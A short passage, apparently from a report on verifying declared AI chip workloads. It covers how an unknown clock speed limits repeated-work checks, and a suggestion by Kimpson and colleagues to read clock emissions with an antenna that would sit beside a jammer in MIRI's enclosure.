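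The second row also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet measure reliably. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the declared work only reduces the limit to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's emissions. In MIRI's enclosure, that antenna would be next to a jammer. The verifier could pause the jammer or subtract its noise, but neither study tested whether the clock would then be readable.
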